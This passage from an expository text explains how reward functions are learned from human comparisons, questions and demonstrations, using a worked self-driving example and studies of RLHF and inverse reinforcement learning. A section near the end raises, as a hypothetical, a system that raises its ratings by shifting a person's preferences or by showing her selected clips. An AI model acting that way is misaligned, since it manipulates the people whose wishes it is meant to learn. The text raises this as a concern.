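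*Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) tests sliders in a driving simulation and finds that they work better than plain choices. Our designer's choice of the patient trip shows only that her penalty for a close pass is above 5/3. If she moves the slider just past the middle, the penalty is probably not far above 5/3, and if she pushes it to the end, the penalty is probably much higher. To tell these apart with plain choices, the engineer would have to show her more trips. To interpret the slider, though, he would need to know what "much better" means to her, since another person might push it to the end for every preference.

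Questions about features help when two trips differ in several ways. If the designer rejects a trip with close passes and hard braking, her choice doesn't show which she minded, so the engineer has to ask her or find trips that differ in only one of them. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) adds questions about features to comparisons and treats both kinds of answer as noisy evidence about the same weights. In simulations, the combination learned rewards faster than comparisons alone, and a laboratory study of driving style followed.

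### Choosing the next question

Pairs chosen at random often repeat what earlier answers have already shown. Sadigh and colleagues instead choose the query with the greatest expected volume removal. After an answer, but before rescaling, the candidates' probabilities add up to less than 1. When our designer picks the patient plan, they add up to 0.5 × 0.007 + 0.5 × 0.99995, or about 0.503, so her answer has removed 0.497. The engineer doesn't know in advance what she will say, so he averages over the possible answers. In the version that Basu, Bıyık and colleagues use in *Active Learning of Reward Dynamics from Hierarchical Queries*, this comes to

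$$\text{expected volume removed} = \sum_{a} P(a)\,(1 - P(a)),$$

where $P(a)$ is the overall probability of answer $a$. With two possible answers, the score is highest when each has a probability of one half.

Sadigh and colleagues' program also builds the trips it compares instead of choosing them from a fixed set. It makes sure a real car could drive them among other moving vehicles. In simulated driving, it found the desired reward faster than methods that didn't select their queries or didn't build them. The researchers then tried it with real people.

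Building each query takes a lot of computation, so later work selects queries in batches. In a study in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024), 10 people each answered 150 queries about driving and another 150 about a throwing task, in batches of 10. That is a lot of queries for a driving reward with only four features. An earlier version of the method, in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018), learned mostly ordinary driving preferences, but one user preferred collisions to leaving the road, and another mistook some collisions for near misses and thought them acceptable if the car kept its speed. The second user may have wanted the same driving as everyone else and misread the clips, but the method can't represent that possibility because it only fits weights to the answers. It was less certain about these two users' weights.

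Volume removal can also score a useless question above a useful one. In our example, the question about the two plans scores 0.49998. If the engineer showed the designer the same trip twice, each answer would have a probability of exactly one half, and the question would score 0.5, the maximum. A program that strictly followed the score would therefore choose to show the same trip twice.

Information gain avoids the problem by subtracting the uncertainty that would remain about her answer even if the engineer knew her weights:

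$$\text{information gain} = H(a) - \mathbb{E}_w\left[H(a \mid w)\right]$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Asking the designer to choose between two identical trips gives 1 − 1 = 0 bits, because she would be guessing no matter what her weights were. The question about the cyclists gives about 0.97 bits. Information gain is therefore higher for questions that the engineer can't answer but the designer can.

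The most informative question may still not be worth asking. A third score, the expected value of information, measures how much better the agent would do after hearing the answer:

$$\text{EVOI} = \sum_a P(a) \max_\pi \mathbb{E}[G \mid \pi, a] - \max_\pi \mathbb{E}[G \mid \pi]$$

Here $G$ is the return and $\pi$ is a policy. If the car has only the patient and close-passing plans, it would choose the patient plan without asking, for a score of −20, because the close-passing plan averages −22.5. If it asks and learns that the penalty is 0, it switches to the close-passing plan and saves 5 minutes. This happens half the time, so the question is worth about 2.5 minutes. If the jerky plan is also available, the car would choose that without asking, for a score of −16. Switching would then save only 1 minute half the time, so the question would be worth 30 seconds, though it would still provide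 0.97 bits of information.

This score also shows when to stop asking questions. After the designer has chosen the patient plan over the close-passing one, the chance that the penalty is 0 is about 0.7%. Even a perfect answer to another question could then save only 0.7% of 5 minutes on average, or about 2 seconds, which is less time than she would need to answer.

### Asking during the drive

In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023) use the expected value of information to decide when a car should ask its passenger a question. They first train the car in simulation on many possible preferences about lanes, speed, acceleration and following distance. On the road, it only has to work out which of these preferences the passenger has. At each moment, it considers questions about pairs of actions and asks the best one only if its expected value exceeds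 a set threshold. For example, a car stuck behind a slower one might ask whether to slow down or change lanes and overtake, because a cautious passenger and an aggressive one would answer differently.

To make this fast enough, Myers and colleagues use two approximations. The car estimates how well an action will turn out by assuming that from then on it will drive as if it knew the passenger's preferences, which is too optimistic. It estimates the value of a question by assuming that it will never get to ask another, which is too pessimistic. Myers and colleagues argue that the two errors partly cancel, but leave the theory to later work.

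They tested the method with 22 people on a simulated highway. Each person first stated a preferred lane and speed, then took five drives with each of three cars. One car asked questions when the value of asking was high, another when it was uncertain how good its best action was, and the third at random moments. People rated the cars from 1 to 7.

| Average result | High-value questions | When uncertain | At random |
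|---|---|---|---|
| Rating: asked at important decision points | 5.3 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Rating: drove the way I wanted | 5.4 | 4.7 | 4.3 |
| Difference from preferred speed | 7.9% | 14.7% | 11.3% |
| Time in preferred lane | 56% | 51% | 47% |
| Number of questions | 8.2 | 10.3 | 8.8 |
| Repeated questions | 0 | 8.5 | 1.0 |

The car that asked high-value questions did best on every measure. Its ratings were all statistically significantly higher than the random car's, but only its rating for asking at important points was significantly higher than the uncertain car's. The uncertain car also wasted most of its questions by repeating them at consecutive steps, so a simple rule against repetition might have narrowed the gap.

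About eight questions were enough, compared with 150 in the earlier study, but the tasks differ. Myers and colleagues' car started with the range of preferences it might encounter. The passengers knew what they wanted, because the researchers had asked them in advance and told them to be consistent. So the study shows that a car can recover a preference someone has already stated, but not that it can find one they have never thought of. It also assumes that people answer immediately, but on a city street the car might pass the cyclist before our designer had finished reading the question.

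### Reward models learned from choices

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies the same idea without a list of features. People compare two stretches of behaviour at a time, which for a language model are usually two responses to the same request. Designers first train a neural network, called a reward model, to predict people's choices, an approach that Christiano and colleagues popularised. Designers then train a policy to get high scores from the reward model.

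For each comparison, the training process calculates a loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the person's choice. Suppose an untrained reward model scores the patient trip, which our designer chose, at −20 and the close-passing trip at −15. The model gives the designer's choice a probability of 0.007, for a loss of about 5. If training lowers the close-passing trip's score to −30, the loss falls almost to zero. Over thousands of comparisons, the network can learn to give lower scores to trips with close passes, even though nobody programmed it to count them.

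Important features can still be missed this way. The engineer no longer has to list close passes, but the clips have to include some, and the people comparing the clips have to notice them. If close passes happen only on narrow streets in the clips, the network might learn to penalise narrow streets. A single network also doesn't show which other scoring rules would fit the answers. An engineer can get a sense of this by training several networks and looking for trips on which they disagree, which are also good trips to ask about.

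### Language models as interviewers

An interviewer who asks open questions can bring up features that aren't on anyone's list. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 as the interviewer. Depending on the interview, it invented cases for the person to judge, asked yes-or-no questions, or asked open-ended ones. Each question took the earlier answers into account.

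The researchers recruited 388 people for three tasks: saying which online articles they would want to read, deciding when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and specifying which email addresses a program should accept. Each person spent five minutes with one method. For comparison, some people wrote their own instructions for the model, and others labelled articles from an existing collection. Everyone then judged a new set of cases, and GPT-4 predicted their judgements from what they had said or written. A method scores higher on the main measure if it leads to good predictions early in the five minutes as well as at the end.

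Li and colleagues report that the interviews often led to better predictions than people's own instructions or labels. People also found the interviews less work, and said the questions raised considerations they had not anticipated. This is evidence that a questioner can uncover unstated preferences before any agent exploits a reward. A language model that asked our designer about other road users might well have prompted her to mention cyclists.

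She would probably have said something like "leave them plenty of room". The engineer would learn a feature from that but not its weight, so he would still need comparisons to find out how long she would wait. The interviewer can also miss situations, just as a person reading the reward can, though current models may miss fewer than the June 2023 version of GPT-4 did.

People in the experiment judged the test cases after the interview, so GPT-4's predictions might be better partly because the interview had shaped those judgements. If the interviewer asked someone about unusual characters in email addresses, for example, the question may have helped her form an opinion, which she then applied to the test cases.

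### Judging outcomes or decisions

Every one of these methods needs an assumption about what people judge when they compare two clips. Most use the sum of rewards within each clip, called its partial return. The regret model, which has predicted people's preferences better, instead uses

$$\text{regret} = \sum_t \left[ V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t) \right]$$

$V^*(s_t)$ is the best expected return available from the current state, and $Q^*(s_t, a_t)$ is the best expected return available after taking the action in the clip. The difference is the expected return lost by taking that action.

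Suppose our designer compares two one-minute clips that start 20 minutes from the destination. In one, the car waits behind a cyclist, and 19 minutes remain at the end. In the other, it takes a wrong turn down an empty street, and 23 minutes remain. Each clip takes one minute, so both have a partial return of −1, and the partial return model predicts she is equally likely to choose either. The wait has a regret of 0 and the wrong turn has a regret of 4, so at sensitivity 1 the regret model predicts she will choose the wait 98% of the time.

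If she judges by regret but the algorithm assumes she judges by partial return, the algorithm has to attribute her choice to something inside the clip. It might infer that she dislikes empty streets and avoid them on later trips, even when they are the fastest way.

The two models also differ when outcomes depend on chance. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* gives the example of a lottery. Partial return is higher for winning than for losing, while regret reflects that buying a ticket was a bad decision. Similarly, a car that overtakes on a blind bend and meets nobody has made a bad decision with a good outcome. If people compare such clips by outcome, they will often reward the car for being lucky.

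A designer's weights may also change during a drive. Basu and colleagues describe a driver who is calm until someone cuts in front of her, and then wants to stop the next car from doing so. A method that assumes fixed weights treats this change as noise. Each of their queries shows an opening scene and then two comparisons, the second of which continues from the trip she chose in the first. They use the answers to estimate a set of weights for each mood and the conditions under which she switches. In simulations, the method recovered changing preferences. But a designer who drives aggressively when annoyed may not want her car to do the same, so weights that predict her choices more accurately could be further from what she would endorse.

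### Training people to fit the model

When people's choices don't match the assumed preference model, researchers can change the model. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* instead tries to change how people choose. Its participants learned the rules and rewards of a simple delivery game, then compared pairs of short routes. Because the researchers had taught everyone the reward function, they could check whether the answers fitted partial return or regret, and whether an algorithm could recover the reward function from those answers.

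In each experiment, a control group answered without special help, while the other groups got help that favoured one of the two models. The table shows whether their answers moved towards that model.

| Intervention | People per group | Towards partial return | Towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the partial return or regret of each route | 39 to 43 | Clear shift | Clear shift |
| Teach people to calculate it | 10 | Clear shift | Clear shift |
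| Teach it in one game and test in another | 10 | Clear shift | No shift |
| Change only the question | 9 | Small shift | No significant shift |

Researchers can show people the numbers only when they already know the reward, so this can't help a designer who is still looking for hers. In the last experiment, they asked the control group which path they preferred. The question that favoured partial return asked which path had "better immediate outcomes", and the one that favoured regret asked which reflected "better decision-making". A further experiment added tunnels that sent the vehicle to random places. One new wording was meant to make people consider where a route left the vehicle, but its only significant effect was to move answers towards regret.

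The interventions usually helped the algorithm learn a reward that led to near-optimal play. The clearest exception was teaching people to calculate partial return in the same game, which made the learned rewards worse. The researchers attribute this to identifiability, since different rewards can fit the same answers. Most of the groups were very small, so a nonsignificant result for a particular wording is only weak evidence that it doesn't work.

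Regret already fitted people's answers fairly well without any intervention. In the experiment with two games, regret fitted the control group's answers better than partial return fitted the answers of the group trained on it. That seems a good reason to change the algorithm instead of training people. The researchers' argument for partial return is that it is simpler to compute, whereas regret requires an estimate of the best possible behaviour, which changes whenever the learned reward does.

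One objection is that this trains people to suit the method. The researchers reply that they change only how people express their reward function, not the function itself. This reasonably describes their experiments, because the participants had learned a fixed scoring system. But a designer who is still deciding how much a cyclist's comfort matters has no such system. If an engineer trains her to judge only what happens within a clip, she may stop giving weight to the risks the car took, and the reward learned from her answers will leave them out too.

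However, every question affects what people pay attention to. If an engineer asks a designer "Which do you prefer?", she has to guess whether to judge the outcome or the driving, and two people may guess differently. Telling her which he means is good survey practice, but it becomes a problem when he picks the meaning that suits his algorithm and ignores what she says about the other. The researchers suggest collecting separate answers about the outcome and the driving, so that she could approve of a lucky trip's outcome while objecting to the decision behind it.

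### When the questions change the answers

An agent that asks questions can also change the preferences it is trying to learn. Suppose our designer has chosen the patient plan, so the probability that her penalty is 5 is about 99%. The car then shows her 30 clips of close passes in which nobody gets hurt. She gets used to them, and when the car repeats its original question, she picks the close-passing plan. The update lowers the probability of 5 to less than 1%. It assumes her weights never changed, so it treats one of her two answers as a very unlikely slip.

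She might have good reason to change her mind, for example if she had overestimated how much room a cyclist needs. But if the car left out the clips in which the cyclist fell, she would probably want to go back to her first answer. The two cases look the same in the record of her answers, and the engineer can tell them apart only by checking what the car showed her and why.

How the system chooses its questions affects how likely this is. The expected value of information assumes that her weights are fixed, so a question does not score higher for changing them, though it may change them by accident. A system trained to get high ratings after a conversation does have an incentive to change her weights, since it can raise its ratings by making her easier to please as well as by improving its behaviour. The experiments described here did not train a system this way, so we cannot use them to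 estimate how often that would happen. They do show that people's answers can change after a short lesson, and sometimes after a change of wording.

People may also change their answers to influence the system. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* cites research in which people sometimes overrode their own judgements because they believed they were training a model and wanted to instil certain norms in it. Our designer might reject every close pass, including ones she would happily make herself, because she thinks a car should set a better example. Her answers would be biased as predictions of her own driving, but they may be closer to the reward she intends for the car.

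As one safeguard, the engineer can choose a few comparisons before the process starts, keep them out of the system's control, and ask the respondent to judge them at the beginning and the end. If her answers differ, he can show her both sets of answers, along with the clips she saw in between, and ask which answers she stands by.

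## Inverse reinforcement learning as elicitation from behaviour

Questions take up a designer's time, and someone has to think of them first. But if our designer drives to work every day, she already chooses between saving minutes and braking gently, and an engineer can learn from watching her. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour. It is the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward function and produces a policy.

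In 1998, the computer scientist Stuart Russell defined inverse reinforcement learning as the problem of determining what reward function an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour in varied circumstances, measurements of what it senses, and a model of its environment. Ramachandran and Amir adopt this definition in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007) and distinguish two uses for the inferred reward function. In reward learning, the reward function is of interest in itself, for example to someone modelling how animals learn. In apprenticeship learning, it is a step towards a policy that does the task as the observed expert does.

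Driving has long been a standard example. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) say that they can drive competently but could not confidently write down a reward function for driving well. They point out that people teach young adults to drive by showing them. A car can't just replay the teacher's movements, because the traffic is different on every trip, but a reward function still applies.

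Suppose our designer drives on a road without cyclists, where slow lorries hold her up instead. The patient plan still takes 20 minutes, and the jerky one still takes 16, with six hard brakings. She drives patiently. The engineer knows that a minute costs her 1 point and wants to find her penalty $b$ for each hard braking. If she always picks the better plan, $b$ is more than 2/3. Her earlier rejection of a jerky ride gave the same limit, but this time nobody had to train a car that drove badly.

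### Making the observed action win

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, start by describing every reward function under which the demonstrator's policy is optimal. Let $a_1$ be the action she takes in state $s$, and let $P_{sa}(s')$ be the probability that action $a$ leads to state $s'$. If rewards depend only on the state, her policy is optimal when, for every state and every other action $a$,

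$$\sum_{s'} P_{sa_1}(s')\,V(s') \;\ge\; \sum_{s'} P_{sa}(s')\,V(s').$$

$V(s')$ is the expected return from $s'$ if she carries on as observed. She collects the reward for her present state whatever she does, so only the next states can make a difference. The states her action leads to must be at least as good, on average, as those any other action leads to. Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive this condition from the definition of an optimal action.

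Many reward functions meet this condition, including one that is zero everywhere. Ng and Russell therefore look for the one that makes her action beat the next best by as much as possible:

$$\max_R \; \sum_s \Big[ Q(s,a_1) - \max_{a \ne a_1} Q(s,a) \Big] - \lambda \sum_s |R(s)|, \qquad |R(s)| \le R_{\max}$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ once in state $s$ and then following the observed policy. The term with $\lambda$ favours simple reward functions that are zero in most states. The limit $R_{\max}$ stops the program from widening the gap indefinitely by scaling up every reward. Because the policy is fixed, each $Q$ is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards, so the problem can be written as a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints.

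In our example, the patient plan beats the jerky one by 6$b$ − 4 points. If the largest penalty allowed is 5 and the program subtracts nothing for large rewards, it picks $b$ = 5, because that makes the gap widest. If it subtracts $\lambda$ = 7 points for each unit of penalty, the amount subtracted grows faster than the gap, and it picks 2/3, the smallest penalty at which the patient plan is still a best choice. The drive established only that $b$ is at least 2/3, and the program's settings determined which value it picked.

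Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis object that the method needs a good estimate of the demonstrator's whole policy, which is hard to get if she seldom visits some states. In some environments there is also no gap to widen, because every action has an equally good alternative. Ng and Russell give another version for when the engineer has only sample trajectories. It replaces the list of rewards for every state with a weighted sum of features. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* describes having only trajectories as the more common situation in practice. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) call this version not very practical, but an important first step.

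### Matching the demonstrator's features

Abbeel and Ng found a way to get a good policy without settling on the right reward function. They add up the features along each trajectory, with the usual discount, and average the totals:

$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t) \,\middle|\, \pi\right]$$

These averages are the policy's feature expectations, $\mu(\pi)$. If the reward is linear, the expected return is $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$, so two policies with the same feature expectations have the same expected return for any weights $w$. If the feature expectations differ by at most $\epsilon$ and the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1, the expected returns also differ by at most $\epsilon$.

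Suppose our designer drives patiently on half her trips and jerkily on the other half. Ignoring discounting, she averages 18 minutes and 3 hard brakings per trip. A car that tosses a coin before each trip to choose between the two plans has the same averages, so it does exactly as well as she does under any weights on minutes and brakings, and nobody needs to know what the weights are.

To find such a policy in a larger problem, Abbeel and Ng's algorithm repeats a short loop:

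1. Estimate the demonstrator's feature expectations from her trajectories, and start with an arbitrary policy.
2. Find the weights under which she outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Train a new policy on those weights and add it to the collection.
4. Stop when no weights give her a margin larger than $\epsilon$. Otherwise, return to step 2.

At the end, a person can inspect the policies and choose one, or the program can mix them as in the coin toss. The number of demonstrations needed to guarantee a good result depends on the number of features, not the number of states. In a simulated grid of 16,384 squares with 64 features, the algorithm came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations. A program that copied the expert's moves needed far more demonstrations because it moved at random on squares where it had not seen the expert.

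Abbeel and Ng also tried the method on a simulated highway. One of them demonstrated each of five driving styles for two minutes, and the algorithm learned to imitate all five. In the "nice" style the driver avoided other cars, and in the "nasty" style he hit as many as he could. As expected, the learned weight on collisions was negative for the nice style (−0.08) and positive for the nasty one (0.23).

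In another style, the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored the other cars, so he crashed into those ahead. The learned weight on collisions was slightly positive, at 0.009, although he had not been trying to hit anyone. The imitation was still good, because the algorithm guarantees similar performance but not accurate weights. The weights would have misled anyone who wanted to know what this driver cared about or to reuse them on a different road.

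### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

An engineer can also keep several reward functions in play and treat each action as evidence about them. Ramachandran and Amir write the posterior as

$$P(R \mid O) \;\propto\; P(R)\, \exp\!\Big(\alpha \sum_i Q^*(s_i, a_i, R)\Big).$$

$O$ is the list of observed states and actions, and $\alpha$ is how reliably the demonstrator chooses good actions. $Q^*$ is the best expected return available after the observed action if $R$ is the reward function. A reward function becomes more probable when the observed actions have high values under it.

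We can apply the softmax choice model to our designer's drive. Suppose the penalty for a hard braking is either 0.5 or 1, with even odds, and her sensitivity is 1. The patient plan scores −20 in both cases. The jerky plan scores −19 if the penalty is 0.5 and −22 if it is 1, so

$$P(\text{patient} \mid 0.5) = \frac{1}{1+e^{1}} \approx 0.27, \qquad P(\text{patient} \mid 1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2}} \approx 0.88.$$

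After she drives patiently, the posterior probability of a penalty of 1 is 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27), or about 0.77. A penalty of 0.5 remains possible under the softmax model because she might have picked the slightly worse plan by mistake. If the model assumed she always chose the best plan, this drive would have ruled out 0.5. If she makes the same choice on a second trip, the probability of a penalty of 1 rises to about 0.91.

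The drive gives the engineer no evidence about cyclists. If he thought penalties of 0 and 5 for a close pass were equally likely before he watched her, he should still think so afterwards, because neither plan included a close pass. A thousand more trips on the same road wouldn't change that. The car's behaviour around its first bicycle will therefore depend entirely on his prior.

The softmax calculation compares the values of the patient and jerky plans, but Ramachandran and Amir's formula includes only the value of the action taken. In our example, that value is −20 under either penalty, so their formula would leave the odds even. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis call this use of the exponential ad hoc and probably the weakest point of the approach.

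Ramachandran and Amir also prove that the best policy under uncertainty is the optimal policy for the average reward function. This is because the return of a fixed policy is a weighted sum of rewards, so averaging the rewards gives the same answer as averaging the returns. The average penalty in our example is 0.77 × 1 + 0.23 × 0.5, or about 0.88. The jerky plan then scores −21.3, so the car drives patiently.

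They also prove a connection between their method and Ng and Russell's linear program. If the demonstrator behaves optimally and the engineer knows her whole policy, the linear program's solution is the most probable reward function under a prior in which most rewards are likely to be close to zero. The program's penalty on large rewards therefore plays the role of that prior.

Realistic problems have too many possible reward functions to list, so the program draws samples from the posterior. Each sample normally requires solving the whole planning problem again. Ramachandran and Amir's sampler, PolicyWalk, saves time by making small changes to the reward function and revising its policy only when a different one becomes optimal. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that its sampler needs much simpler computations at each step and scales better than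 PolicyWalk.

### Comparing whole routes

Softmax models of IRL usually apply to one action at a time, which can distort the probabilities of whole routes. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) illustrates this with three equally good routes between two places. At the first junction, a driver can take route 3 or a road that later splits into routes 1 and 2. A model that applies softmax at each junction gives route 3 a probability of 50% and the other two 25% each, although the driver has no reason to favour route 3.

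Their alternative assigns a probability to each complete path $\zeta$. When actions have predictable results, this is

$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\theta \cdot f_\zeta}}{\sum_{\zeta'} e^{\theta \cdot f_{\zeta'}}},$$

where $f_\zeta$ contains the path's feature totals and $\theta$ contains the weights. Each of the three routes now has a probability of one third. Among all the distributions that match the demonstrator's average features, this one has the highest entropy, so it adds no preferences between paths beyond those that the features require.

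To fit the weights, the program moves them in the direction

$$\tilde{f} - \sum_\zeta P(\zeta \mid \theta)\, f_\zeta,$$

which is the demonstrator's average features minus the model's. Suppose our designer drives patiently on three trips out of four, so she averages 1.5 hard brakings. With a penalty of 0.5 per braking, the model expects her to drive jerkily 73% of the time and brake hard 4.4 times per trip. That is too many, so the program raises the penalty. At about 0.85, the model expects 1.5 hard brakings, and the program stops.

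Ziebart and colleagues used the method to learn how taxi drivers in Pittsburgh choose their routes. They collected more than 100,000 miles of GPS data from 25 drivers over 12 weeks, and described each route with 22 features, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns. Given the start and end of 7,403 trips held out of training, their model predicted routes that matched 78.8% of the distance the drivers covered. The best version of the action-by-action model matched 77.7%, and predicting the fastest route matched 72.4%.

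The improvement over the older model is small. These figures also measure how well the weights predict the routes taxi drivers take, and a passenger might have wanted a different one.

### Demonstrations as evidence of utility

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis formulated IRL as a preference elicitation problem, rather than just treating the two as similar. The demonstrator is the decision maker, and her actions are the choices that reveal her utilities. Their formulation assumes that her utility is the discounted sum of rewards she expects to receive, and that the engineer knows how the environment works but can't see the rewards.

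Their model separates what she wants from how well she pursues it. It has three parts:

- **A prior over reward functions**, $\xi(\rho)$, describes what she might want before anyone has watched her.
- **A prior over policies given a reward function**, $\psi(\pi \mid \rho)$, describes how someone who wants $\rho$ might behave.
- **A posterior** combines both with the actions she took.

For a finite list of reward functions, the posterior is

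$$\xi(\rho \mid a, s) = \frac{\xi(\rho) \int \prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\; d\psi(\pi \mid \rho)}{\sum_{\rho'} \xi(\rho') \int \prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\; d\psi(\pi \mid \rho')}.$$

The product is the probability that a policy $\pi$ would have taken all the observed actions. The integral averages it over the policies that someone with reward function $\rho$ might follow. The chance of each next state doesn't appear because it is the same whatever the person wants, so it cancels out. For example, the chance that a traffic light turns red doesn't depend on whether the driver hates braking. The engineer still has to know how the environment behaves to work out which actions are good under a given reward function.

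The second prior lets the engineer be unsure how careful the designer is. In their experiments, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis assume a softmax policy with an unknown sensitivity. Suppose the designer's sensitivity is equally likely to be 1 or 0.1. At 0.1, she hardly discriminates between the plans, and would drive patiently 48% of the time with a penalty of 0.5 and 55% of the time with a penalty of 1. Averaging over the two sensitivities gives likelihoods of 0.37 and 0.72. The posterior probability of a penalty of 1 is therefore 0.66 instead of 0.77, because her choice is weaker evidence if she may have chosen carelessly.

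Their basic algorithm is a Metropolis–Hastings sampler, which explores the posterior one candidate at a time:

1. Draw a reward function and a sensitivity from their priors.
2. Work out the softmax policy that they imply.
3. Calculate the probability that this policy would have produced the observed actions.
4. If the probability is higher than for the current candidate, switch to the new one. If it is lower, switch with a probability equal to the ratio of the two.

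With the sensitivity fixed at 1, a sampler for our example always accepts a proposed move from 0.5 to 1 and accepts 31% of proposed moves back. In the long run, 77% of its samples are at 1, which matches the posterior probability of that value. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis built a second sampler that estimates the rewards the demonstrator received at each step.

They tested both samplers on two kinds of simulated task. In the random decision problems, each of four actions led to a different quarter of the states, though the quarters could overlap. In the random mazes, each attempted move succeeded 70% of the time and otherwise sent the agent to a random neighbouring square. They averaged results over 100 runs on randomly generated environments of each kind. The demonstrator always followed a softmax policy, so it made mistakes.

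They compared the two samplers' policies with the demonstrator's own policy and with those produced by Ng and Russell's linear program, PolicyWalk and the game-theoretic method MWAL. They measured how far each policy's expected return fell below the optimal policy's under the demonstrator's true reward function.

| Policy | Result against the demonstrator |
|---|---|
| Basic sampler | Consistently better, even when the demonstrator was nearly optimal |
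| Sampler that also estimates received rewards | Sometimes better, but less consistent |
| MWAL | Close to the demonstrator, never better |
| PolicyWalk and the linear program | No better on average, and often much worse |

A program can outperform its demonstrator by learning what she wants from her choices without copying her mistakes. If our designer's true penalty and sensitivity are both 1, she drives jerkily on 12% of her trips and averages −20.24 points. A car that infers a penalty of 1 drives patiently every time and scores −20. But if it wrongly infers 0.5, it drives jerkily every time and scores −22, worse than her own average. Abbeel and Ng's feature matching avoids that risk, but a car that matches her averages also reproduces her mistakes.

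The researchers tested Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis's samplers under favourable conditions. The demonstrators followed softmax policies, as the samplers assumed, and the researchers could generate rewards from a known family. A human demonstrator offers neither advantage. The researchers also knew the true reward function, so they could tell an improvement from a mistake. If our designer's car drove differently from her, she would have to judge for herself whether its driving was closer to what she wanted than her own.

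In a follow-up, *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011) call the softmax form awkward and hard to justify. They instead propose a prior on how far the demonstrator's policy falls short of the best one. Suppose the engineer knows that our designer always drives patiently. Driving this way loses her 1 point per trip if the penalty is 0.5, and nothing if it is 1. If he is 60% sure that she never gives up as much as a point, he puts 60% of his belief on a penalty of 1 and splits the other 40% evenly between the two penalties, so a penalty of 1 gets 80% in total. With this prior, he has to judge how good a driver she is, which may be easier than judging her sensitivity.

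The follow-up also covers several demonstrators whose preferences may differ. It estimates a reward function for each, along with a distribution that describes the group. If half the drivers in a city were patient and half jerky, a single reward function might describe none of them well.

### How IRL and preference elicitation are related

Both methods infer utilities from choices and can use the same probability model. If the engineer had asked our designer to choose between the patient and jerky trips, and she had picked the patient one, his softmax likelihoods would again have been 0.27 and 0.88. Her drive gave him the same evidence without a question. The methods differ in how they gather and use evidence.

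| | Preference elicitation | Inverse reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Answers to questions | Observed actions |
| Who chooses the situations | Usually the person asking | Usually no one; the engineer takes behaviour as it comes |
| What she chooses between | Usually fixed options, such as two products | Actions whose consequences unfold over time |
| Aim | Her utilities | Her utilities, and a policy at least as good as hers |

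The most important difference for our designer is that asking questions lets him choose the situations. He can ask the driver about a cyclist whenever he likes, but if he only watches, he has to wait until she meets one. However, her driving may reveal things he would never have asked about.

The engineer also knows less about which alternatives the driver considered when he only watches her drive. If he asks her to compare two trips, she sees both, but when he watches, he has to assume that she knew what else she could have done. If it never occurred to her to drive jerkily, her patient trip shows much less about how she feels about braking.

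Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis estimate preferences from a given demonstration in a given environment. They call active querying, or choosing what to ask or observe next, an interesting direction for later work. Their paper therefore unites IRL only with the part of preference elicitation that interprets choices, not the part that selects questions.

An earlier proposal shows that none of these differences is essential. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Evaluation* (da Silva, Costa and Lima, 2006) replaced the demonstrator with an evaluator who picks the better of two policies. The algorithm chooses the comparisons, as in elicitation, but the options are ways of acting in a dynamic environment, and the aim is to find a policy. Sadigh and colleagues' comparisons of driving trajectories also combine features of elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning.

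Da Silva and colleagues' experiment also shows that asking questions can leave the same gap as watching. Three simulated robots learned how an evaluator weighed walking, doors and stairs in a rescue mission. One of them could neither open doors nor climb stairs, so it needed only three questions to find its best policy and learned almost nothing about the weights for doors and stairs. When a robot that could open doors was given those weights, it scored −0.870 on one of the missions, when the best possible score was −0.768.

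### Combining demonstrations and questions

An engineer can combine demonstrations with questions by using the posterior from the demonstrations as the prior for the questions. After our designer's drive, the engineer has 0.78 bits of uncertainty left about the braking penalty and 1 bit about the penalty for a close pass. The drive has already reduced his uncertainty about braking, so he can start by asking about cyclists. Palan and colleagues combined demonstrations and comparisons in this order.

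*Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) notes that researchers who use neural networks typically train on demonstrations first and then adjust the reward model to fit people's preferences, and that developers of language models do much the same. This works well in practice, but the network may forget something that only the demonstrations showed. It is also unclear how to add other kinds of evidence, such as examples of what not to do.

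*Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that training in several stages is more complicated, while a method that learns from both sources at once may receive conflicting signals. Our designer could easily cause this by braking hard when she is late for work and then rejecting every jerky trip the engineer shows her.

A demonstration can also be a bad starting point for questions. Suppose our designer is concentrating on braking gently as she drives, and squeezes past a cyclist without noticing. An engineer who takes the drive as evidence of her preferences will conclude that she doesn't mind close passes, and will need his first few questions to correct that mistake.

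Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, try to prevent this by sorting the features before asking anything. Their program looks for signs in the demonstrations that the teacher neglected a feature, and uses a language model to identify features that are irrelevant to the task. It then builds a new prior:

- It keeps what the demonstrations showed about features that the teacher handled well.
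- It discards what they showed about neglected features and treats every weight as equally plausible.
- It assumes that the weights of irrelevant features are close to zero.

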